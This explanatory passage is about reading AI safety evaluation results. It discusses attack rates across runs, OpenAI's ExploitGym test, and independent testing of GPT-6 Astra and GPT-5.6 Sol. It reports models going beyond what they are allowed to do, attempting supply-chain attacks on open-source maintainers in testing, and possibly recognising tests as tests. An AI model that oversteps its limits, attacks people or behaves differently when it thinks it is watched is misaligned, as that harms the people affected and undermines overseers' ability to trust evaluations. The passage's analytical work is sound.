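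A gap between two models is stronger evidence of a real difference when it comes from more runs. In an invented example, one model attacks in 7 of 24 runs and another in 1 of 16. If both had the same underlying rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about 8 percent of the time. With 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs each, the percentages would be the same, but chance would produce such a gap only 0.3 percent of the time.

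OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a version of ExploitGym that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond what it is allowed to do. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards did so 48.2 percent of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0.0 percent of the time. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI's launch announcement used this comparison but left out independent testers' less flattering results, which are in the model's system card.

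The two tests count different things, so their rates can't be compared directly. But the models' order reverses between the tests, so it seems more likely that each model goes wrong in particular situations. If one model were more prone to break rules in general, it would normally do worse on both tests. OpenAI knew about the Hugging Face incident when it prepared GPT-6 Astra for release, and may have trained away the behavior in similar situations without removing it elsewhere.

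Another possibility is that GPT-6 Astra recognized one test as a test more readily than the other. OpenAI lists this awareness as a limitation of its evaluations. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. These tasks are closer to ordinary work than either security test, so the result is a better guide to everyday use. But most copies could still fail in a particular situation even if the average rate is lower.

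All copies of a model have the same weights, so an attack rate of, say, 30 percent in a simulation would not mean that three in ten copies are bad. The model might attack by chance in any run, or it might always attack in particular versions of the scenario. In the second case, a real situation that resembled one of those versions could lead every copy that met it to attack. Running each version many times and reporting its results separately would show which explanation is closer to the truth.
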